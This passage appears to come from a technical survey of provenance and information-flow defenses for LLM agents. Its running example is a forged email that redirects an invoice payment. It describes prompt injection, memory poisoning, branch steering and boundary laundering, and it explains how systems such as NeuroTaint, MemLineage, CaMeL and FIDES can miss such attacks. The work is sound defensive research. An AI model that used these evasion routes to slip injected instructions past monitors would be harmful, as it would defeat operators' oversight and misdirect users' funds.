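
### Sufficient inputs and actual influence

Suppose that the overseer reruns version A's last model call without the email and gets the same payment. She now knows that {u, v, i} is enough to produce the payment, which is a good reason to let it stand. But the email may still have influenced the original call. {u, v, e} is enough too, so if getting the same payment without a document proved that the document had no influence, the amount would have come from neither the invoice nor the email. The model may have copied the amount from either document or from some mixture of the two, and both reruns are compatible with all of these.

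The rerun also covers only one output. For example, the email might tell the agent to forward the invoice to an outside address after paying it. The payment would be the same with or without the email, and the damage would come in the next call.

### Making a new call from trusted inputs

The harness doesn't have to find out what influenced the original call if it can replace that call with one whose inputs it controls. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in a method that gives outputs less restrictive labels than the join would:

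1. The harness runs the model on the full context and gets an output y.
2. It looks for a less restrictive label that might be enough. For each candidate, it keeps only the items whose labels are no more restrictive than the candidate, and measures how well the model still predicts y.
3. If the prediction is nearly as good as before, it runs the model again on the smaller context.
4. It returns the new output, with the new label.

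The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the n tokens of y the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n).

A smaller context passes if it raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ. The number of tests depends on the number of label combinations, not the number of subsets of the context. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", one test is enough.

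In version A, the trusted context is u, v and i. The payment is easy to predict from these, so the harness repeats the call without the email and labels the new payment as trusted. In version B, the trusted context doesn't contain 9083, so the perplexity should rise sharply, and the payment stays untrusted.

Because perplexity averages over tokens, one decisive token may barely change it in a long output. Suppose the request in version B is 100 tokens long and, without the email, the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the first digit of the account number and almost 1 to every other token. The perplexity rises only from 1 to about 1.05. With λ = 0.1, the harness would wrongly classify the email as having no effect on the request.

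In step 3, the harness discards the payment to 9083 and reruns the model on trusted inputs only, and the model would then presumably pay 4471. The new call is correctly labeled trusted because the join rule applies to its smaller context. Without the second run, the harness would have put a trusted label on the attacker's account number. The email can still affect whether the harness replaces the call, but not what the new call contains.

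Siddiqui and colleagues prove that their search finds all the least restrictive labels that pass the test, provided that adding documents never makes y harder to predict. They note that real models don't always meet this condition, and that the search may then return a label more restrictive than necessary. In their experiments, the method found exactly the right label at least 75% of the time on each dataset. They also compared it, in simulated agent conversations, with a baseline that prompted the model to predict the label. The method's label was less restrictive than the baseline's in more than 85% of cases.

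The method can't help when the agent needs the untrusted input. If Acme has really changed banks, the new account number is only in the email, and a call without the email would send the money to the old account.

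## Influence on decisions, across sessions and through missing information

Copied or reworded text is the easiest sign to spot that an input affected a tool call, but an input can affect a call without any of its text appearing there. An email may lead the agent to choose a different tool, even if none of the email's words appear in the arguments. The agent may also save an account number from an email to memory and use it days later, when the email is no longer in the context. Or it may act because a search found nothing or because the harness refused an earlier call.

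### Explicit and implicit flow

Security researchers have studied influence without copying since the 1970s. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, distinguish explicit flows from implicit ones. An explicit flow from x to y doesn't depend on the value of x, as in the assignment y := x. In an implicit flow, the value of x determines whether some other assignment to y runs. In their example, x is either 0 or 1:

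y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

At the end, y always equals x, although no statement copies x. If x is 1, the second assignment never runs, but y still reveals the value of x.

Suppose the email in version A also asks for same-day payment, and the agent therefore calls wire(4471, 1200) instead of pay(4471, 1200). The arguments are unchanged, so they don't show that the email affected the choice of tool. The user's request u has this kind of influence in every version.

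*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains why a monitor that watches a program run has trouble with implicit flows. When x is 1, there is no second assignment for the monitor to check. To be safe, it has to treat everything after the "if" as dependent on x, which causes label creep. An analysis of the program's text can do better, because it covers both branches and can relax the label once they rejoin. It is still inexact. For example, Denning and Denning's method can reject the harmless program "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z", whose last step can never run. This kind of analysis can't be applied to a language model, because the model has no such program text.

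An older definition, strong dependency, needs only inputs and outputs. Cohen introduced it in 1976, according to the lecture notes *Language-Based Security* (Chong and Guo, 2024). An output of a deterministic system strongly depends on an input if changing only that input can change the output. This definition suits a language model well, but dependence is hard to rule out. If blanking the email changes the call, the call depends on the email, but if the call stays the same, a different wording of the email might still have changed it.

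### How NeuroTaint audits a run

Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint, a program that searches an agent's log for influence from outsiders. Its user lists the sources (tools that may return an outsider's text, such as an email reader) and the sinks (tools with serious effects, such as payments). For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint takes three steps:

1. It finds the sources that could have reached the call, using a graph of the agent's tool calls. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels of the sources with the entry. When a later session retrieves the entry, NeuroTaint restores them.
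2. It looks for the source's content in the call's arguments. The first test is for a random marker that NeuroTaint itself added to the source. The second measures how many characters or words the texts share in the same order. The third converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning and compares those. The fourth repeats this for short pieces of the source, because one sentence barely affects the overall score of a long web page.
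3. If all four tests fail, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence.

The second test divides the length of the shared sequence by the length of the shorter text and reports a match if the result is 0.15 or above. That threshold is very low for an account number. If the program compares characters, 4471 matches version A's email because both contain a 1, and one shared character out of four gives 0.25.

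The third step resembles a test for strong dependency, but it replaces the second run with a prediction. The judging model may mispredict what the agent would do, and Cai and colleagues warn that the confidence it outputs is not a calibrated probability. The questions to the judging model averaged 457 tokens, so the histories were probably much shorter than a working agent's conversation.

NeuroTaint also neutralizes only one source at a time. If two emails both contain a request for same-day payment, it could miss the influence of both, because neutralizing one leaves the other in place. Other tests that remove single inputs have the same limitation.

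### The TaintBench results

Cai and colleagues also built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. They designed 200 of the 400 scenarios so that outside content reaches or influences a sink. In 40 of these, the content affects only which call the agent makes, and in 30 it crosses from one session or agent to another. Most of the other 200 contain both a source and a sink but no flow between them. Two of the researchers reviewed all the scenarios and finalized the labels before comparing detectors. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each result is the majority outcome of five runs.

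The baseline imitates FIDES, the labeling system of Costa and colleagues. In the table, precision is the share of flagged scenarios that had a flow, and recall is the share of flows that the detector found.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Changed choice of call, found | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Across sessions or agents, found | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
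| Same topic but no flow, wrongly flagged | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The gap in F1 is less impressive given that a detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would score 0.667, well above the baseline. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a fault in the setup than a limit of labeling. Costa and colleagues' own rule counts everything in the context, so within a session it should miss very little but raise many false alarms.

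The benchmark also suits NeuroTaint, since the same people designed both around the same types of flow. On two benchmarks by other researchers, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored nearly the same (0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and 0.760 each on part of ToolEmu). But those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so they are a poor test of the difference between the two systems.

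A more worrying detail of the setup is that "safe-control policies" have a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If these are the policies for scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the detector was given some information about which scenarios were safe. False alarms would then be more common on real logs, where nobody knows beforehand which runs are safe.

TaintBench labels each scenario by what should happen in it, regardless of what happens in a particular run. When the agents ran on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues attribute this to attacks that the model stopped before they reached a sink. In such a run, NeuroTaint could correctly report no influence and still have the result counted as a miss.

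The payment could trigger a false alarm like the 14 involving shared topics. In version A, the email and the invoice state the same amount, so NeuroTaint would probably flag the email even if the model took the amount from the invoice.

The audit adds about a quarter of a second per run. Because it happens after the run, it couldn't have stopped version B's payment, but it could help the overseer choose which past payments to review.

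### Sources of stored memories

Suppose on Monday the agent reads version B's email and saves a note, m, that Acme's account is 9083. On Thursday the user asks it to pay another Acme bill (request u′, invoice i′). The email isn't in Thursday's context, so Thursday's log leads back only to the note.

Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that a digital signature on the note doesn't help, because it shows that the agent wrote the note but not what the agent based it on. Their system therefore stores links from each memory to the items it came from, with a weight on each link for how much the item influenced the memory. It treats a memory as untrusted if a chain of links connects it to an outside source and every weight in the chain reaches a threshold τ.

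This is a semiring calculation. The strength of a chain is the minimum of its weights, and the strength of the outside influence is the maximum over all chains. The memory is untrusted if that maximum is at least τ.

Repeated summarizing can break the chain that links a memory to its untrusted source. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fourth has a weight of about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22. With a threshold of τ = 0.3, the fourth summary is still untrusted but the fifth counts as trusted, even though both go back to the same email. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of five, but a lower threshold also marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

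MemLineage stopped all three types of memory attack in the main test, while signatures alone stopped one. But this test used fixed attacks and no real model calls, so it shows that the rule works when the weights are right but doesn't show that anyone can estimate them well. A smaller test used a real model on six banking tasks in a deliberately vulnerable setup. The attack succeeded on all six tasks without MemLineage and on none with it.

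### Why-not provenance

Database researchers call an explanation for a missing answer its why-not provenance. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) uses the fact that a row is missing from a query's result for the same reason that it is present in the result of the opposite query. The paper's example query returns pairs of cities that are connected by train with one change but not directly. Seattle to New York is not in the result. PUG checks each of the four cities in the data as a place to change trains and shows which connections are missing. For a change in Washington, both the connection from Seattle and the connection to New York are missing.

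PUG uses only values that occur in the database or the query, because the explanation would be endless if it had to cover every imaginable city.

Some other methods look for rows that would make the missing answer appear if they were added. *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* (2026) proves that finding the smallest such addition is tractable for a large class of queries, but leaves annotated rows to future work.

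Polynomials can include absences if each variable has a partner. Grädel and Tannen (2017), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, use p for the presence of a fact and p̄ for its absence, and set p · p̄ = 0 because both can't hold at once. They rewrite a condition until every "not" applies to a single fact, which turns "and" into "or" and the reverse. Version A's payment has the polynomial u · v · (i + e), so its absence has

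ū + v̄ + ī · ē.

There is no payment if the request is missing, if the directory row is missing, or if both documents are.

The same method handles the rule against paying vendors with a payment stop, s. The payment's polynomial becomes

u · v · s̄ · (i + e) = uvis̄ + uves̄,

so both derivations now show that the payment relied on there being no stop. The overseer can also score that absence. If the list of stops is often out of date and s̄ has a score of 0.5, version A's trust score falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

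*Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) defines paired versions of polynomials and of why-provenance, but not of lineage, because lineage doesn't distinguish addition from multiplication. Setting p · p̄ to 0 would therefore also set p + p̄ to 0, as though a fact could be neither present nor absent.

### Denied calls

Refusing an agent's request can reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to request a protected record. The harness refuses, but the refusal may show that the record exists, and the agent can mention this in a later message to an outsider. The message copies nothing from the record, so a graph of successful calls and their results doesn't link the message to the refused request.

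Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) checks each tool call before it runs. When ARM denies a call, it adds it to its provenance graph and draws an edge from it to the next call the agent makes. ARM then blocks any call reachable through such an edge.

The edge shows only that one call followed another. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block harmless calls and miss a leak several calls later. In the payment example, a rule might stop version B's payment to 9083. If the agent then corrected itself and called pay(4471, 1200), ARM would block the correct payment. Taken literally, the published algorithm would record this second denial, block the next call because of it, and so on for the rest of the session.

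The evaluation covers three hand-built attacks, only one of which involves a denied call. ARM blocked all three, while a baseline that checks only whether a value appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Chinaei reports no large-scale runs with real models and no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often ARM would interrupt ordinary work.

### Writing these dependencies as polynomials

If the agent's decisions followed a known query, polynomials could express all of these dependencies, with some additions to the record:

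| Dependency | Polynomial | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| The email asks for same-day payment, so the agent uses wire | uvie + uve² | The tool's name as another value in the result |
| No message asks for same-day payment, so the agent uses pay | uviw̄ + uvew̄ | A paired variable, w̄, for the absence of such a message |
| Thursday's payment uses Monday's note | u′i′m | Permanent identifiers for inputs, and provenance stored with each memory |
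| The agent mentions a protected record after a refusal | ud | A variable, d, for the refusal |

The existing algebra can represent the email's influence on the choice of tool. But the choice of the ordinary tool can depend on missing information, much as y in Denning and Denning's program depends on an assignment that never runs.

To trace Thursday's payment, the overseer replaces m with the note's provenance. If she treats Monday's model call as a black box with u, v, i and e in its context, m is uvie and the payment's polynomial is u′i′uvie. If the email turns out to be forged, the polynomial becomes 0, even though Thursday's agent never read the email. The substitution is exact, but the note's provenance is only as accurate as the black-box assumption about Monday's call.

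A refusal is text in the context, so the model receives it like any other input, and d doesn't need a partner. The code that produced the refusal can have its own provenance. If d depends on the protected record r, and r is secret, the ordinary rule for secrecy levels makes the later message secret too, so the leak can be detected without ARM's special edge. However, under the black-box assumption, label creep also makes every later call secret.

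A "no results" message is also ordinary text. If it comes from a complete search of the payment stops, its provenance is s̄. But the model may receive the same message when the search timed out or covered the wrong table, and then s̄ would be wrong.

Some missing information leaves no message in the log. Version A's agent may have paid 4471 partly because no email announced a new account, but its log has no entry for an email that nobody sent. PUG can limit the missing rows it considers to those made up of values in the database, but an email could contain almost anything, so the overseer has to decide in advance which absences to represent as variables.

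## Agent designs that keep dependencies computable

An agent's dependencies are hard to trace mainly because the harness puts everything the agent has read into one context and lets the model choose the next action from it. Some newer designs give the model that chooses actions much less to read. Ordinary code does the rest, and a program can trace its data flow. Each model call is still a black box, but it has only a few inputs.

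The two best-known designs, CaMeL and FIDES, build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and requests tool calls, but doesn't read untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change the quarantined model's answer, but can't make that model send a payment.

### A plan written before the data arrives

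Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable, whose contents the planning model doesn't see.
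3. When the program needs a fact from free text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function. The interpreter stores the answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps two lists for every value: its sources, and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their lists against the company's policies.

For the request to pay Acme's bill, the planning model might write this program, in which `ask` calls the quarantined model:

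```
row = look_up_vendor("Acme")
invoice = open_invoice("Acme")
email = find_email("Acme")
amount = ask("What amount is due?", [invoice, email])
pay(row.account, amount)
```

The planning model hasn't read the email, so the email can't affect which program the model writes. If the model writes this one, the agent pays account 4471 in both version A and version B. The forged email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but the money would go to Acme's account on file. If Acme really has changed banks, the program still pays the old account.

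The provenance of this payment is easy to work out. The whole program depends on the request u, the account comes from the directory row v, and the amount comes from the invoice i and the email e. Because the quarantined model reads the two documents together, the black-box assumption gives the polynomial uvie. A more carefully written program would have the model read each document separately and use the email's amount only if the invoice had none. Ordinary code would then choose between the documents, and the payment would have the same polynomial as version A's query, uvi + uve.

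The log of an unconfined agent can't show that the two documents are alternatives. CaMeL's lists of sources don't show it either, because they are closer to lineage than to a polynomial. But the program CaMeL runs contains this information, so a developer could extend the interpreter to record it.

Anyone can also analyze the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker that does this. One of its example rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. The checker treats every answer from the quarantined model as tainted, so it would reject both programs above. A program could pass by copying the amount from a field of an invoice that the company has marked as trusted.

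The interpreter can miss dependencies that arise through implicit flows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap, which Garby, Gordon and Sands identified in their work on *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents and their information flow. For example, if a program sets `urgent` to true only when the email asks for same-day payment, the interpreter may leave `urgent` marked as trusted when the email doesn't ask for it. In this case, a better interpreter could fix the problem, because the program text contains both branches.

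### Hiding tool results in variables

In FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, the model chooses one tool call at a time and doesn't need a complete program in advance. If part of a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see the date of an email, but a name such as `#email.body` in place of its text.

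The model can use that name as an argument of a later call, and FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call. The call and its arguments have separate labels. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The model requests the emails, has the quarantined model summarize them, and sends the variable that holds the summary. It chooses all three steps without reading any of the emails, so the decision to send is trusted, but the summary is not, because an email could corrupt it.

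When the model's next step depends on what a variable contains, the model can inspect the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. It is safer to have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and let the main model inspect only that answer. FIDES ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, through a choice from a list, to free text, and includes the format in the label. A policy can then allow a payment that depends on an untrusted yes or no but refuse one that depends on untrusted free text.

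In version B, the agent could ask whether the email announces a new account, and hold the payment for the user if the answer is yes. Whoever wrote the email can influence that answer, but can't get the number 9083 into the decision. The protection weakens as answers accumulate, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Whether an agent can finish a task without looking at the data depends on the task. Costa and colleagues define a task by the user's request, the available tools and the set D of states the data might be in at the start. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

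⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, where the intersection is over all d in D.

Otherwise the task is data-dependent. Their examples count a reference to a variable as the same argument whatever the variable contains, so Version A's payment is data-independent. The agent can look up the vendor, open the documents and pay the amount in the documents to the account in the directory, whatever the numbers are.

The task "Deal with Acme's latest email" is data-dependent. The email may ask for a payment or for a copy of a contract, and the two requests need different sequences of calls. Only the email's text distinguishes them, so any agent that handles both correctly must let that text influence its choice of action, though its designer can limit how much.

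An agent's decision doesn't always depend on untrusted data, though. In a banking task from Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asks the agent to change a password if any transaction looks suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, which outsiders can write, and showed the model the dates and amounts. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading any untrusted text.

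A CaMeL program can handle a data-dependent task with an "if" for each case the planning model foresees. Outside text may then determine which branch runs, an effect Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering, but it can't add a branch. How much protection this gives depends on the number of branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares CaMeL programs for simple office tasks with programs for agents that operate a whole computer. The office programs average 3.7 branches, of which 1.9 depend on a model's answer. The computer-use programs average 39.7, of which 24.2 do, so an attacker has many more paths to choose from.

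Even in a data-independent task, the arguments to tool calls may be untrustworthy. For example, an agent could send the directory row and the email to the quarantined model on every run, ask which account to pay, and pay whichever account the model returns. The sequence of calls would never change, but in version B the money could go to 9083.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Its attacks place prompt injections in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues labeled the data, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. They compared FIDES with a basic planner, an ordinary agent loop that adds every tool result to the conversation.

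With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues found on inspection that these were blocked calls or actions that the policies allowed.) So the policies are what guarantee security, and the advantage of FIDES is that the agent can still do more of its work under them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings:

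| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Basic, with policies | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, with policies | 50.0 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues report gains of 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, over the basic planner with policies. These figures are percentage points. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES with policies still has a task completion rate 23 points lower with o1 and 34 points lower with GPT-4o. Some of that loss is intended. For example, many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of the tasks as data-dependent, most of them in banking and Slack.

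The version of FIDES in these tests didn't have fixed output formats, because Costa and colleagues found them unnecessary for most of the tasks. The results therefore don't show how well limited inspection works.

The policy for sending money also checked only whether the model had chosen the call in a trusted context, and ignored the labels of the arguments. It would allow version B's payment if the model, without reading the email, passed a variable containing the email's account number. Zero successful attacks therefore shows that FIDES stopped injections from taking over the agent's decisions, but not that it would catch a false account number. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that requires trusted arguments. It would block this payment, but it would also block an honest one to Acme's new account.

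CaMeL has similar drawbacks. It completed 49 of the same 97 tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, with policies and no attacks.

### Open-ended tasks and newer models

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes such designs look more useful than they are. It counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Costa and colleagues count more tasks as data-dependent, probably because a planner can handle some of those without replanning, by foreseeing all the cases and writing a branch for each.

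The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life, which take about seven steps on average. In each task, the agent has to adapt its plan and follow a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop may refuse to complete an order until the agent enters a one-time password from an email.

CaMeL completed none of these tasks, with or without attacks, on any of the models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without any defense, those two models completed 62% and 72% of the tasks, respectively. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't include steps that the planning model didn't anticipate.

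The setup may have contributed to CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of prompt injection defenses, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. It also classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, although even those may involve an unexpected step such as a password check. The zero is good evidence about CaMeL as published, but weaker evidence about every design that plans first. DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can revise it during the run, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let through fewer than 1% of attacks. Without a defense, the same model completed 53% of the tasks and let through 38% of attacks.

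Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, using AssetOpsBench rather than AgentDyn. AssetOpsBench is a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four specialized agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models evidently write better plans, but most of the remaining failures came from committing to a program before seeing any data, which better planning can't fix when the next step appears only in the data.

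The security benefit is also harder to see with strong models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on this resistance, because in a large public competition, some attacks tailored to their targets worked on every leading model tested.

Provenance can also be lost when one agent sends a request to another. Suppose the main agent copies the text of version B's email into a message that asks a payment agent to pay Acme. The payment agent treats the message as its user's request, so its record traces 9083 to a trusted request instead of to the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, a few attacks succeeded on two older models, all through boundary laundering. In their proposed fix, the main agent writes the message using only trusted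 information and sends everything else as variables that keep their lists of sources. With this change, no attacks succeeded, and the average completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by about 3 percentage points.

Some researchers prefer to leave the agent unconfined and look for unusual behavior. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) learns from earlier runs where each tool's arguments normally come from, and sends doubtful calls to further checks. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. This makes it far more useful for open-ended work than a system that completes no tasks. But the agent itself reports the sources of its arguments, so the record is only as reliable as those reports.

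### Reasoning written as a logic program

A CaMeL program is ordinary code, so someone has to work out its polynomial. If the agent's reasoning took the form of database queries or Datalog rules, the semiring calculations would apply directly. Version A's payment needs three rules:

```
pay(Account, Amount) :- request(Vendor), directory(Vendor, Account), due(Vendor, Amount).
due(Vendor, Amount)  :- invoice(Vendor, Amount).
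due(Vendor, Amount)  :- email(Vendor, Amount).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". The first rule needs all three of its conditions, and the last two rules are alternatives, so the provenance is again uvi + uve. Deriving it requires no assumption about how a model combined the documents.

A model would still have to turn the documents into facts, and perhaps write the rules. A developer can give each of these steps its own variable. If x stands for the model's reading of the email, the payment's polynomial is uvi + uvex. An overseer who later finds that the model misread the email can set x to 0, which leaves uvi, so the invoice still supports the payment.

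Some researchers have started to combine language models with logic programs. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) mentions a system by Gann and Gertz that turns retrieved text into modules in Prolog, a logic programming language. Running the modules produces a trace that links each reasoning step to its source. Wang and Wu regard it as the working system most similar to their own proposal, a framework for choosing which facts to give a language model.

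PAGR gives every statement one of three statuses. A base fact comes directly from an accepted source. A derived fact follows from base facts by declared rules and has a proof that a program can check. Everything else is a hypothesis, including anything a language model suggests. A high score from a model can move a hypothesis up the search results but can't change its status.

Wang and Wu prove several properties of this arrangement:

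- Applying the rules repeatedly always comes to an end, because each round only adds facts and there are finitely many possible facts.
- If the base facts are true and the rules are valid, every derived fact is true. The first round can produce only true facts from true ones, and the same holds for each later round.
- Replacing any or all of the learned components doesn't change the test for whether a fact is certified, though it can change which certified facts the search finds.

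They call the complete retrieval system a "mathematical blueprint", and the proofs don't show that it would retrieve better information in practice. The guarantee of truth depends on the sources. If the company accepted version B's email as a source for bank accounts, "Acme's account is 9083" would become a base fact, and everything derived from it would have a valid proof. The rules can't contain negation, so they couldn't express a ban on paying vendors that have a payment stop.

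PAGR also covers only the facts that reach the model. If an agent received a certified fact that Acme's account is 4471 and then requested a payment to 9083, every proof would still be valid. To extend the guarantee to the payment, the harness would have to derive the payment call from the rules, as in the three-rule program above.

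## Checking a tool call's provenance before it runs

Before running a tool call, the harness can apply a rule to the call's provenance record to decide whether to run the call, block it or refer it to a person. CaMeL and FIDES apply such rules and also restrict what the planning model may read. Other systems let the agent read everything and check only what it does.

These rules differ from access control, which determines who may read or change which data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) defines a data flow policy as one that also depends on which inputs contributed to which outputs. The payment agent is allowed to read outside emails and send payments. The company wants to stop only those payments whose account number came from an outside email.

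### Policies over derivations

Some agents act by writing database queries, and the provenance of a query's results can be computed exactly. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, use this to enforce policies on SQL that agents write. Their main example is a tax agent that goes through credit card receipts and adds the deductible ones to a table of expenses. Its queries have to follow three rules:

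- Privacy: a result must combine the receipts of at least two people, unless an administrator runs the query.
- Grounding: every expense must derive from a real receipt, because the agent might invent one.
- Tax law: no more than 50% of a meal may be deducted.

Suppose the agent tries to deduct more than half of a restaurant bill. The expense satisfies the grounding rule because the receipt exists. It satisfies the privacy rule because the agent has its user's permissions, and this user is an administrator. It breaks the tax rule, so the system leaves it out of the table. (The exemption for administrators looks risky, since any agent that an administrator runs escapes the privacy rule.)

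Policies like these can't depend on how the database happens to write a polynomial. The database's optimizer, which replaces queries with faster equivalents, may produce either side of this equation:

t₁s₁ + t₁s₂ = t₁(s₁ + s₂)

A policy that counted the inputs in the expression would count four on the left and three on the right. Its result could then depend on the optimizer's choice, which the policy's writer can't foresee. Summers and Wu therefore apply policies to the bag of monomials, which lists every monomial, including repeats, after the expression is multiplied out. For version A's payment, the bag contains uvi and uve regardless of the order in which the database performs the joins and the union.

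Each monomial acts as a row in a temporary table, with columns taken from the inputs in that monomial, and the policy is a condition on the table. The condition can use counts, sums and maxima, so a company can decide how to treat alternative derivations. If the policy forbids outside emails in every derivation, both versions of the payment fail. If it requires at least one derivation without outside emails, version A passes because uvi does not contain e, and version B fails because uei and ue² both do.

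Summers and Wu's policy language is called PGN (Provenance Guard Notation). If a query produced the payments, the company could write this policy:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Requests, REQUIRED Directory
SINK Payments
CONSTRAINT Requests.vendor = Directory.vendor
       AND Directory.account = Payments.account
ON FAIL KILL
```

SINK specifies the table whose new rows the system checks. SOURCE specifies the tables whose contributions it checks for, and REQUIRED means that a payment fails if no row from that table contributed to it. KILL cancels the whole query. REMOVE instead drops only the offending row, and a company can also supply its own function, such as one that reports the violation. Version A passes because u and v are in both derivations and v contains the account 4471. Version B fails because no directory row contributed to it.

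A policy protects only the columns it checks. The tax agent's grounding policy compares the expense's identifier with the receipt's, so an agent could take the identifier from a real receipt for coffee and attach an invented item and price. To prevent this, the policy would also need conditions on the item and price columns.

### Checking without storing the provenance

Summers and Wu's program, Passant, rewrites each query so that it also computes the few figures the policy needs. This avoids most of the slowdown from capturing the full provenance of every result to check afterwards, which they put at anywhere from 20% to 10,000-fold.

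Suppose a query joins two tables and adds up the values 3 and 4, and a policy requires the largest of these values to be more than 3. The slow method runs the query, joins the total back to the original tables to recover the rows behind it, and then finds the largest value among them. Passant's version of the query computes the total, 7, and the maximum, 4, in the same pass. It then checks the maximum against the policy and drops it from the result.

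Because of the evaluation theorem for semirings, the system never needs to build the polynomial. The rewriting also keeps the optimizer from changing the verdict, since the optimizer has to preserve the extra column's value like any other column's. A few conditions don't fit this scheme, such as a condition on the maximum of a sum of columns from two different tables. Passant handles part of those queries with the slower method.

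Summers and Wu tested Passant on the monotone queries in TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, with five database systems. On average, the rewritten queries ran about as fast as the originals. In the detailed tests on one system, DuckDB, the slowdown stayed below 10% for every query but one, which Passant had to restructure to count its derivations. A method that captured full provenance slowed some of the same queries by a factor of 20 to 750. The main policy in these tests was a single threshold that every row satisfied, so the results show that simple checks add little running time, but how much elaborate ones would add is less certain.

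A language model can also judge whether a query follows a rule. In one test, GPT-5.2 and Passant each checked 1,000 changes to the status of database records, 30% of them invalid. Neither made a mistake, but Passant was about a hundred times faster. Passant was more accurate than language models in a different test, where the models had to check up to 32 policies using a query and the first 100 rows of its result.

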